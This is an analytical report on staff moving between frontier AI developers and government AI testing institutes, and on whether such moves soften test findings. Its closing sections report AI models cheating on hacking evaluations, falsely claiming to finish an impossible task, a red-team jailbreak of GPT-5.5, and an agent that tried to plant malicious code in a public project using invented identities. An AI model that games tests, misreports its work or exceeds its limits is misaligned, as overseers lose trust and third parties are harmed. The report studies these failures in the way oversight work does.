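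Leung and Irving left their full-time posts in the 2026 change of leadership, but a harsher report in 2027 would not by itself show that people from developers had made the institute gentler. Most of the testers presumably stayed, and the harsher report could also result from the institute's move to the Cabinet Office that summer, under a new prime minister, or from changes in the models it tests.

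### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

Clifford's case is the most fully documented because two parliamentary committees asked about it. The dispute was over his role as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which he had held since the agency began in 2022. ARIA is a public body that funds high-risk research in fields from neurotechnology to climate science, and it does not test AI models.

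Matt Clifford was the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 and helped to build the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the institute, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. The department recorded him as a member of the institute's advisory board from 3 November 2023, the day after the summit ended, and elsewhere in the same document called him its vice-chair. He also wrote the government's plan for using AI in the economy.

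Chris McDonald (2026), the science minister, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that officials had learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to work for Anthropic. The officials considered whether he could do both jobs and in August agreed on safeguards with the department's interim permanent secretary. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and further measures would prevent the company from benefiting from information from ARIA.

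Clifford's appointment as Anthropic's managing director of international affairs became public on 2 September. He would lead the company's work with governments outside North America and remain chair of ARIA. Anthropic told The Stack that he would report to its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, in a policy and global affairs team of 70.

ARIA was also a customer of Anthropic, with a commercial licence like those it had with other AI providers. Anthropic said that Clifford had not taken part in or seen ARIA's commercial discussions with the company. ARIA's executives had held these discussions behind an "ethical wall", which keeps information from people with a conflict of interest, and had used outside lawyers.

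Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected on 4 September. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called Clifford's double role a "clear conflict of interest" and asked how officials had assessed it before allowing it. She also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal. Recusal works when a conflict affects only a few decisions, but the chair of a research funder whose projects often involve AI would have to miss many discussions or stay for some that indirectly affect a new employer.

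Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day. He wrote that he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The Guardian, however, reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, according to The Next Web. At the request of the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, he agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor.

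On the day of the announcement, Liam Byrne, chair of a second committee, the Business and Trade Committee, sent Reynolds six questions. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he asked for the assessment, the advice and the safeguards to be made public, and asked whether ministers would review the rules on movement between senior policy posts and large technology companies. He wanted an answer by 11 September, but no reply appears to be public.

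McDonald wrote back to Onwurah on 18 September with stricter terms for the remaining seven weeks. Clifford now had to stay out of decisions affecting the wider AI sector if they could give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic. Clifford could not use his position as chair to help the company's fundraising or public profile, and ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying the terms. McDonald expressed confidence in these safeguards but asked officials for ways to strengthen the department's procedures. McDonald did not include the August assessment in the letter or explain when recusal would not be enough.

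Nobody has alleged that Clifford did anything improper, but the department misjudged what Parliament would accept. Officials had a month to examine the arrangement privately and approved it, yet it ended four days after it became public. Publicity was the effective check in this case, and it was possible only because Clifford was prominent enough for his new job to make the news.

It is less clear what the case means for the testing institute. The department described his advisory board seat as "ongoing" in February 2025. Onwurah, Byrne and McDonald do not mention the seat in their letters, and it is uncertain whether he had given it up by September 2026 and, if so, when. Leung's appointment as vice-chair three weeks after the Anthropic announcement suggests that at least that title was free by then. If he was still on the board on 2 September, he was advising the institute while working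 for a company whose models it tests, which would be a closer conflict than the one at ARIA. If he had left long before, he is a former adviser who later joined a developer.

In either case, Clifford took knowledge with him. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government can weaken the state's position when it later argues for caution. Anthropic could gain from understanding how British officials think about access to models even if Clifford had treated it exactly like its rivals while in government.

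Clifford's appointment is also a weaker signal to testers than the rewards for favourable reports in De Chiara and Schwarz's model. Everyone at the institute could see from his new job that Anthropic values people who know governments, but there is no sign that he ever wrote a report on an AI model.

The same is true of the former prime minister Rishi Sunak, who has taken roles at Anthropic and Microsoft. The Guardian grouped Clifford's move with others, including that of George Osborne, a former chancellor who works for OpenAI. Because these people are politicians and policy advisers, their moves are evidence about developers' political connections more than about how anyone tests a model.

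### Testers, secondments and the missing staff list

The AI Security Institute advertises "senior alumni" of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times wrote that many of the institute's employees had walked away from far higher pay at AI companies. That could mean they resigned from a developer or turned down an offer from one, and only those who resigned moved from a developer to the institute.

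No named example has come to light of an ordinary researcher moving between a frontier developer and the institute, in either direction. This is weak evidence that such moves are rare, because the press seldom covers job changes by staff such as red-teamers. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported Nitarshan Rajkumar's departure in August 2024, but he was a founding member of the institute, and his departure was news partly because he had announced it himself on X.

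Research papers could fill some of the gap, since they list their authors' employers. A researcher listed under the institute one year and OpenAI the next has probably moved. But a paper that lists both the institute and a developer may only reflect a joint project, and the institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind that could produce such papers. Staff who work on secret tests may publish nothing, so counting moves from papers would miss some of the people whose moves matter most.

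Secondments from developers are similarly hard to trace. The institute tells applicants that its standard benefits may differ for people on secondments and consulting contracts, so it evidently uses or expects to use both, but it does not name the other employers. No secondment from a frontier developer to the UK institute is publicly known. One documented secondment was from the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI to the department that then housed the institute. It is public only because Clifford, a relative of the person seconded, had to declare it.

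The institute's hiring methods may make departures more frequent. Civil service jobs normally require open competition, which is slow, while the people the institute wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. In 2024 it therefore asked the Civil Service Commission for exceptions. The Commission piloted "class approvals", which let the institute fill a limited number of specialist roles without a separate approval for each person, provided candidates passed several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission later enlarged the scheme and extended it to other organisations.

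Such exceptions give departments specialist skills for a fixed period. People hired this way know from the start that they will need another job, so the hope of working for a developer could influence their behaviour more. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves only at Pay Band 2 and above, roughly the rank of director, so most testers would not appear.

Calculating the rate of movement between developers and the institute would require a full staff list, which the institute has not published. It had about 200 staff, including policy and operations, according to the June advertisement for a director. The institute's phrase "senior alumni" would fit whether 10 or 40 of its roughly 100 technical staff came from frontier developers. The outflow is even less certain, because calculating it would also require knowing everyone who has left since 2023 and where they went.

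Even a complete list would not show whether former developer staff had changed the findings. To find out, a researcher would need to know who worked on each test, what they concluded, and what other competent testers found in the same version of the model. The institute could supply the names and conclusions from its files, but the comparison would require a second team with the same access to the model, which the developer would have to grant.

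## Who has moved in the United States and other countries

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US center, later joined Anthropic, one of the first two companies to give the center access to its models. Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI, joined the center in 2024. In September 2026 he also joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. Collin Burns left Anthropic to become the center's director in April 2026 and lost the job within days. The American record has more information about senior people than the British one, but just as little about ordinary testers.

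| Person | Earlier career | Role at the US center | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | White House economic adviser | Director, February 2024 to February 2025 | Joined Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI until 2021, then a nonprofit | Head of AI safety from 2024, later senior technical adviser | Joined the OpenAI Foundation board in September 2026 while still an adviser |
| Collin Burns | OpenAI and Anthropic | Chosen as director in April 2026 | Replaced within days |
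| Chris Fall | Energy Department, then the nonprofit MITRE | Director, April to July 2026 | Resigned |
| Arvind Raman | Purdue University | Acting director from July 2026 | Still acting director in November 2026 |

### Elizabeth Kelly's move to Anthropic

Kelly came to the center from the White House, where she had advised President Biden on economic policy. An administration official told TIME that she had worked on Biden's executive order on AI from the beginning. Her business experience was in finance. According to Concordia's short biography, *Elizabeth Kelly*, she had helped build the start-up United Income and was a senior vice president at Capital One Investing, which bought the start-up.

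The center signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, under her leadership in August 2024. The agreements covered access to models and joint research on measuring a model's abilities and risks and reducing those risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The center planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

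Kelly left in February 2025, within weeks of President Trump's return to office. Trump had already revoked the executive order that led to the center's creation, and the new administration's plans for the center were unclear, as Insurance Journal reported. So she had a good reason to leave even without an offer from a developer.

By December 2025, Kelly was Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, a job that involves working with nonprofits. She wrote in Fortune that she was drawn to the company by the belief that AI should benefit more than the organizations with the most money and technical expertise (Kelly, 2025). She must have started within ten months of leaving the center. Her exact start date and the date she first talked to Anthropic about a job would help show whether she could have been considering the move while she was director.

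If Kelly had wanted to please a developer, she could have accepted a shorter testing period, access to fewer models, or a promise to keep results private in the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The announcement describes the same terms for both companies, so there is no sign that she favoured Anthropic. Both might still have got lenient terms, but that would not be surprising, because the center had no power to demand access. The timing also counts against a career motive, since nobody knew then who would win the November election and Kelly may well have expected to stay.

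Kelly's move to Anthropic is a stronger signal to the center's staff than Matt Clifford's was to staff in London, because she ran the body that tested Anthropic's models. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, experts learn from such hires what a favourable report will earn them. But a director's job differs from a tester's, which makes the lesson less clear. Staff could conclude from her move that Anthropic rewards leniency, or that it values people who can set up an organization and negotiate with large companies. To decide between these explanations, they would need to know what happened to individual testers who had reported serious flaws in Anthropic's models, and no such cases are public.

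Like Clifford, Kelly brought inside knowledge to Anthropic, in her case about how the center negotiates. That knowledge is less directly relevant to her new job, because her published role concerns nonprofits rather than governments.

### Paul Christiano's return to OpenAI's orbit

Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, appointed Christiano as the center's head of AI safety in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Some staff reportedly objected to the choice. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the answers they prefer.

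In the roughly three years between leaving OpenAI and joining the government, he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and started a project to test developers' models from outside. That project now belongs to METR, a separate nonprofit. Those three years gave any loyalty to OpenAI time to fade. He also gained some of his testing experience in nonprofit work, which is weak evidence against the claim that only developers can train good testers.

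Raimondo named four other leaders on the same day, from Stanford University, the University of Southern California, the White House and another part of the Commerce Department. None of their official biographies lists a job at a frontier developer. The center therefore started with one senior leader from a developer, but he was in charge of designing and running the tests.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano was joining its board. The nonprofit foundation controls and owns a significant share of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds OpenAI's models. Christiano also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the company, and became a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

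Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported his appointment to the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, and wrote that he "served" at the center, which suggests he had left. But the foundation described him as a current senior technical adviser at the center. The foundation is more likely to be right, since it was announcing its own appointment and added a footnote about how he would handle the two roles.

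According to that footnote, Christiano will recuse himself at the center from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". US law already bars officials from matters in which an organization they help to direct has a financial interest, so it would have required some of this recusal anyway. The recusal from model evaluations goes further, because it also covers models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and every other developer.

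### What the recusal leaves him to do

In 2024 the Commerce Department gave Christiano three main tasks: to design and run tests of frontier models, to give guidance on conducting such tests, and to give guidance on reducing the risks they revealed. The recusal clearly ends the first task.

The second is harder to judge. Suppose the center writes a manual on how to measure whether a chatbot helps a beginner make a weapon. Writing it doesn't involve evaluating a particular model, so Christiano might be free to help. But the center may later use the manual to test OpenAI's models, and a small change in the method, such as how many attempts the testers make, could determine whether a model passes. The manual would then affect OpenAI as surely as a decision about one test would.

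Guidance on reducing risks raises the same problem. If a recommendation told all developers to keep their models' internal files on better-protected computers, OpenAI would have to pay for that protection to follow it. The US center has testing agreements with only five developers, so almost every general question about frontier AI affects OpenAI.

Under a narrow reading of the recusal, Christiano could still influence most of the center's methods and standards, while a broad reading would limit him to basic research, advising on hiring, and explaining technical matters to officials who know less about AI. The recusal sounds strict, but how much it restricts him depends on which reading applies, and the footnote does not define its terms.

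A recusal also applies only to later work. Christiano had already helped the center evaluate frontier models, including their abilities relevant to national security, and the center has tested unreleased models from several companies. If he saw confidential details of a rival's model, he still knows them when he attends a meeting at OpenAI. He may be careful not to share them, but the rival has to trust him. A developer that did not trust him could give the center less access next time, and the center could not require more. The ban on all evaluations helps by preventing him from learning anything new about rivals' models through tests.

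His work at OpenAI creates a difficulty in the other direction. The center might find a way around the safeguards on a new OpenAI model and send the company its results. Christiano would have to stay out of the matter at the center, but his committee at the foundation might have to decide whether OpenAI's response is good enough. He would then be assessing the work of people he advises. The announcement mentions no recusal on the OpenAI side.

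This could make OpenAI safer without making the center more lenient. A weak test is less likely to reassure a committee member who knows what good testing looks like. The foundation praised Christiano as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. Organizations tend to speak well of their new board members, but his published views and career make the description plausible.

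Christiano's conflict of interest seems more direct than the one that ended Clifford's time as chair of ARIA, because the center tests OpenAI's models and ARIA doesn't test any. But Clifford led ARIA and took a full management job, while Christiano only advises the center and will oversee OpenAI from a nonprofit's board. Christiano's recusal is also much wider than the one British officials first agreed with Clifford.

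### Four days in April

The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead the center in April 2026. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and, since December 2024, at Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported on 23 April that the department had picked Chris Fall instead. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve but gave no reason beyond wanting to go in a different direction.

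According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials had asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributed his removal to his ties to Anthropic and reported that he was director for four days.

Burns may never have begun the job. Mitchell wrote that the department replaced him while he was still being onboarded, and corrected an earlier version of the story that had said he would leave the center. ABC News reported that the center's director was hired and then fired. These accounts could all be true if Burns had formally joined the payroll but had not yet taken charge. Whether he started matters because a working director might have seen confidential material about other developers' models. It does not affect the question of leniency, because nobody could have changed the center's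 testing in four days.

At the time, the administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. The company had told the Pentagon that it could not use Anthropic's models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, then declared the company a supply chain risk, and the two sides went to court. Mitchell noted that the government had not cut all ties with Anthropic, since the NSA was reportedly using its Mythos model.

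Burns's appointment gave anyone worried about the revolving door grounds for concern, since he would have gone directly from a developer to the top of the body that tests its models. But the reported objection looks more like hostility to one company than concern about developers in general. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and none of these accounts describes that as a problem. Five months later, the center's senior technical adviser was able to join the OpenAI Foundation's board, although an adviser has much less authority than the center's director.

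Burns had reportedly given up Anthropic stock to take the post, possibly at a large cost. That would have removed the financial incentive that comes from holding shares in a former employer, but he still lost the appointment. Giving up shares doesn't change where a person used to work or what a president thinks of the company.

The episode may discourage other people from leaving developers for the center. A researcher who resigns from a well-paid job and gives up stock now risks having the government withdraw its offer within a week over a quarrel the researcher had no part in. Those who do join may also learn that a gentle report on an unpopular company can hurt their careers. That would push the center's staff to be stricter with Anthropic than with its competitors. This bias differs from capture but would be no better for the accuracy of the tests.

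### Chris Fall and the vacant post

Fall had not worked at a frontier developer. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government. MeriTalk reported that he had also held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and in the White House science office. His appointment shows that the government can find experienced scientific managers outside frontier developers, though managing scientists requires different skills from breaking a model's safeguards.

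Fall resigned in July after three months. Quartz (2026) reported that the department gave no reason. An unnamed department official told Axios' *Scoop* that his appointment had always been temporary. In April, however, the department had announced him as the center's next director and praised the leadership he would bring, without suggesting that the appointment was temporary. The official may have been telling the truth about a private understanding, but the department would also have reason to make a sudden departure look planned.

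Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director. He had been in charge of NIST for less than a month and was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University. In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by 8 November, according to ABC News. The center then had no full-time leader, and its acting director had not come from a frontier developer.

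In October the White House planned to move three senior officials from the center into its own offices, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Reuters did not have their names. The move would be within government, so it would not be a case of the revolving door, but it complicates any comparison over time, as does the 2026 change of leadership in London. A researcher who found that the center had become more lenient after Kelly's departure would have to allow for two changes of mission, a series of leaders and the growing role of the White House.

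### A count of former Biden officials

The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that opposes corporate influence in government, has tried to count such moves. By August 2026, its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) had identified more than 100 senior Biden administration officials who had gone on to work in the AI industry. The group's newsletter *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) reports that OpenAI had hired 22 of them, Anthropic 14 and Meta 9.

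Those three companies account for 45 people, less than half of the total. The group defined the industry broadly, including chip manufacturers, lobbying organizations, consultancies with AI clients and investment firms with large stakes in AI start-ups. It searched for former officials at these firms, judged their seniority from their titles and duties, and checked their careers against biographies and government records. This is a reasonable way to find examples, but it leaves out junior staff.

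The count covers the whole executive branch, and most of the people named in the newsletter had nothing to do with testing AI. Two of OpenAI's recruits had worked in the Commerce Department, but in the office that paid companies to build chip factories. Others came from the Defense Department and the National Security Council and now work on national security policy or sales to government. Anthropic's recruits have similar backgrounds. Like the hiring of British politicians and advisers, these hires are evidence that developers want people who understand government, but not that they want people who have tested their models.

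There is also no rate to show whether 22 people is a lot. Calculating one would require knowing how many senior Biden officials there were, how many left for jobs in industry, and how many went to banks or law firms. The AI industry was growing very quickly in these years, so it would probably have hired more former officials even if it had no special interest in them. The group acknowledged that the Trump administration's cuts had pushed some career officials out of government, but did not think this excused their choice of employer.

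The Revolving Door Project wants a future Democratic administration to refuse senior jobs to the people on its tracker, so the tracker lists former Biden officials and leaves out departures from the Trump administration. Researchers can use it to find leads if they check each case, but it is a poor basis for comparing administrations or estimating how often testers leave for developers.

### Borrowed staff in the US government

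The US government also takes people on secondment, for example under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits. The original employer can keep paying them. For-profit companies are not eligible, so Google could not use the act to lend an engineer to the center.

Industry money can still reach such postings indirectly. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) examined Jason Matheny, who founded a technology policy center at Georgetown University and held senior White House posts in 2021 and 2022. Matheny brought in staff whom Georgetown continued to pay, with the government reimbursing the university. According to the newspaper, the staff pushed for policies that Anthropic supported, and they and Matheny had ties to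 a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic.

Each link in that chain weakens the inference. The staff did not work for Anthropic, which was only founded in 2021, and people can favour a policy because they believe in it. The funder may also have chosen to support people who already held those views. Still, the case shows how a donor with a stake in a developer can help decide which experts are available to the government. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, similarly thinks that fellows in Congress should not work on issues in which their funders have a specific interest.

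None of this happened at the testing center, which did not exist yet. At least one of the center's leaders, the Stanford political science professor Rob Reich, joined on public service leave from his university, in 2024. He had a job to return to, so he had less need of one at a developer.

In December 2025, the federal personnel office announced the US Tech Force, which is meant to recruit about 1,000 technology specialists into government for terms of around two years. Its corporate partners include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and companies can nominate their own managers for a period of public service. A manager on leave from OpenAI would have a job there to return to, which would make their position at the center more awkward than Christiano's was in 2024. No such placement at the center is publicly known.

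### Institutes in other countries

Records from other countries are sparser, and the people they name mostly come from universities or from companies that do not build frontier models. The first director of Japan's institute, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurer Sompo Japan and had earlier worked at IBM. Japanese ministries and companies have long exchanged staff, so borrowed employees would not be unusual there. It matters which company lends them, because an engineer from a developer would be returning to the company under test. An engineer from an insurer might want AI models to be thoroughly tested, since the insurer would be a customer for them.

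South Korea placed its institute in a public research organization and appointed a professor, Kim Myung-joo, as its first director. Singapore built its institute around a research center at Nanyang Technological University. Australia announced its institute only in November 2025, so there is little record of staff moves yet. Placing an institute in or near a university makes it less dependent on recruits from developers, but does not remove the connection, because computer science professors often consult for technology companies or spend a year working at one.

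Part of the Canadian institute's research goes through a program at CIFAR, a research organization, which made Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto one of the program's two directors. Before he became a professor, Papernot was a research scientist at Google Brain, which Google later merged into Google DeepMind. As with Christiano, several years and another employer came between his job at the developer and his role with the institute's research program.

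The revolving door poses a greater risk to the European Union's AI Office than to any of these bodies. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models, so a lenient official in Brussels could save a company a lot of money. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, the company could then credibly offer more in return. The office hires technical specialists on temporary contracts, so they will need another job afterwards, like the UK institute's fixed-term recruits. It also uses seconded national experts, but they generally come from member states' public administrations and return to them afterwards.

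The AI Act also created a scientific panel to advise the office and warn it about dangerous models. Its members must be independent of any AI provider. That rule would exclude someone in Christiano's present position, but a researcher who left OpenAI some years ago and kept no ties to it could still apply.

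## What lab experience brings to the institutes and how strict their findings have been

The argument for hiring from frontier developers rests on four claims: few people know how to test advanced AI models, most of them work for the developers, an institute cannot teach the skill quickly, and tests go wrong without it. If an institute could train its own testers in a few months, it would have little need to recruit from OpenAI, however rare the skill was. Good evidence supports the claim that testers are scarce, but the other three claims are less certain.

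### Pay and scarcity

The British government pays AI testers far more than its normal rates. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a job advertisement from mid-2026, lists most salaries between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a base salary and a "technical allowance". At the top level the base is £71,525 and the allowance is £73,475, so the allowance more than doubles the salary. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base into a pension, about £20,700 at that level. The government probably could not fill these jobs without paying so much extra.

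Developers pay much more. Many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times, which did not report individual figures. A $2 million package, for example, is worth about £1.5 million. Someone who takes the institute's top salary instead would earn over £1.3 million less if that package covers a single year, or about £227,000 a year less if it covers four.

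The hypothetical gap of £455,000 used earlier to calculate the value of job prospects lies between those two figures. If we again assume that a tester would spend four years at the developer, one extra percentage point in the chance of a job there would be worth between about £9,000 and £54,000. Either amount could tempt a selfish tester on a salary of £90,000.

Developers pay for people who can build products, so their high salaries don't prove that they employ the best testers. A researcher whose knowledge of training is worth $2 million to OpenAI may be no better at breaking a chatbot than a lower-paid security expert. Scarcity evidently makes hiring slow and expensive, but the institute has still hired more than 100 technical staff on its own salaries. No count of its unfilled posts appears to be public, so it is hard to say how many more people it would hire if it could.

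The US center has a more serious problem, because its whole $10 million budget would cover the salaries of about 51 people at the top British rate, or five at $2 million each, with nothing left for computers.

### Learning the work outside a developer

The institute does not require its testers to have worked at a developer. When it advertised research posts on a team that studies whether tests of AI models remain reliable, it asked for hands-on research with large language models, good research code and an ability to "poke holes in safety claims". For engineers, it listed experience with models of more than about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as useful but not essential. People probably get that experience most easily at a large company. It also gave credit for mentoring schemes such as MATS, which trains newcomers to AI safety research.

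A job advertisement shows whom an institute would accept, not necessarily whom it hires. But the institute also told applicants that their colleagues would include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

Researchers who don't work for a developer can practise on nearly up-to-date models. The AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A university researcher can attack an open-weight model, retrain it and examine its inner workings without asking permission.

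Outsiders cannot easily learn how a developer trains and guards its own unreleased models. The institute needs that knowledge to review developers' safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. Someone who has written a safety case at OpenAI will have a good idea of what a developer might leave out. This seems the strongest reason to hire from developers, especially as they tell the institute little about training. However, nobody has publicly traced a particular finding to such inside knowledge.

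Xander Davies, who came from Harvard and led the red team at 25, is the best evidence that people can learn to attack models outside the developers. He may have learned a good deal from colleagues who had worked at developers, such as Geoffrey Irving. But if a few experienced people can teach the rest, an institute doesn't need many.

Experience from a developer also goes out of date. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate the tasks become about 34 times longer in two years. A tester who left OpenAI two years ago may know its managers and habits better than its current models. An institute that relies on fresh inside knowledge therefore has to keep hiring from developers. The alternative is to train existing staff on the models the institute receives, which can keep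 their skills current.

### Specialists and outside evaluators

Some tests need knowledge more naturally found outside AI developers. When the US center tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, it worked with other parts of the government to see whether the model could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. A biologist or an intelligence analyst may judge the model's answers better than an engineer who has trained chatbots. The center found no broad increase in dangerous biological abilities compared with an earlier GPT-5 model that OpenAI had set up not to refuse requests.

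OpenAI published that result in the GPT-5.5 system card, a document on the model's abilities and safeguards, along with findings from three outside evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, spent eight days testing two early versions and found that the later one outscored every human expert on SecureBio's written tests. Irregular, a security company, tested the model's hacking ability. Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI systems, gave the model an impossible programming task. The model falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

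No company would choose to advertise that last result, so outside evaluators can evidently produce critical findings. But they share the institutes' problem. They depend on developers for early access and may employ developers' former staff, and in this case their findings reached the public through a summary in OpenAI's own document.

Results on a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, seem at first to favour the UK institute's testers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models' safeguards under identical conditions. It broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK institute, however, had broken GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards in every round of testing before its launch, sometimes within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's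 system card.

The two teams may have faced different safeguards. Before releasing the model, OpenAI blocked the specific attacks that the institute had reported, although the institute expected further work to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI was also measuring what a reliable attack would cost, not whether an expert team could find one. Davies came from a university, so a better result from the red team would be weak evidence for the value of having worked at a developer.

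### What a critical finding looks like

The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Claude and Gemini. This shows that its testers do find problems, but not how strict they are, because even a fairly lenient team would find some gaps if every model had large ones. The individual reports are more informative about strictness.

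The AI Security Institute's early report *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* replaced the models' names with colours such as Red and Purple, so readers could learn that a model was unsafe but not who made it. By 2026 the institute was naming models and their makers, so it had become clearly stricter about what it publishes.

The AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* in April, six days after Anthropic announced the model. The institute reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

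The institute cautioned that these numbers did not show whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed in a second simulation, of industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial ones.

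Such a report may not be critical of Anthropic. The company had already said that the model was too dangerous to release widely, and an official finding that it could hack better than its rivals supported that claim and might even help sell the model. High scores for dangerous abilities are therefore a poor measure of a tester's independence. A finding that the safeguards fail is better evidence, since a developer has no commercial reason to want it.

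The UK institute's red team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that works across a range of forbidden requests. It defeated the safeguards on every malicious hacking query that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and released the model, even though the institute had been unable to check whether the final safeguards worked because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI provided.

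### Cheating models and an accident

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a report on whether models break the rules of its hacking tests. In each test the model has to find a hidden string of characters, and the rules limit where it may look. The report describes models that searched the internet for the answer, attacked the system they were running on, or probed the testing software to make it leak the solution. A setup mistake made one model's task impossible, and that model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert.

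The institute used another AI model to search the records for cheating and checked this monitor against examples staff had found by hand. It presented the rates as lower bounds because the monitor could miss cases. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports the rates for 475 runs per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when the institute asked them about it afterwards.

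Jade Leung, who had come from OpenAI, was the institute's chief technology officer when it published these results, and all three OpenAI models did worse than both Anthropic models. This is evidence against simple favouritism towards a former employer, but only weak evidence, because an automated monitor did the counting and left staff little room for leniency. Staff had more freedom in choosing which models to include. None of the five was a Google model, but the institute may have had an ordinary technical reason for that.

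A more serious case followed within days. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August, disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during a hacking test. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the test's limits, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most came from one agent's sustained effort, so the 19 actions weren't independent events.

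That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm.

The institute criticized its own testing as well as the models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and it had no monitoring designed to follow the test in real time. Some task instructions were wrong, which led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. The institute admitted it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved, and it planned an independent review by the nonprofit METR.

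Hiring more staff from developers might not have prevented this. The institute described its settings as common practice in frontier AI testing, so recruits from OpenAI or Anthropic would probably have brought the same habits. Its security team found the problem when it noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. People can learn to spot such traffic at an intelligence agency or a bank.

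The institute is gentler in its recommendations than in its tests. In the Mythos Preview report, it advised organisations to install security updates and control who can use their systems, but asked nothing of Anthropic. After the accident, it set out lessons for itself and other evaluators. In the report on cheating, it suggested that training models not to cheat would be a more fundamental fix, though this might not be easy. It did not call for a model to be delayed or withdrawn in any of the three reports. Staff ties to developers could explain that restraint, but so could the institute's lack of power over releases or its need for access to the next model.

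### Dependence on access

Developers affect the institute's findings through the access they give, however hard its testers try. In the study of cheating, the institute lacked full access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to leave both out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating. A tester with no links to OpenAI would have had the same difficulty.

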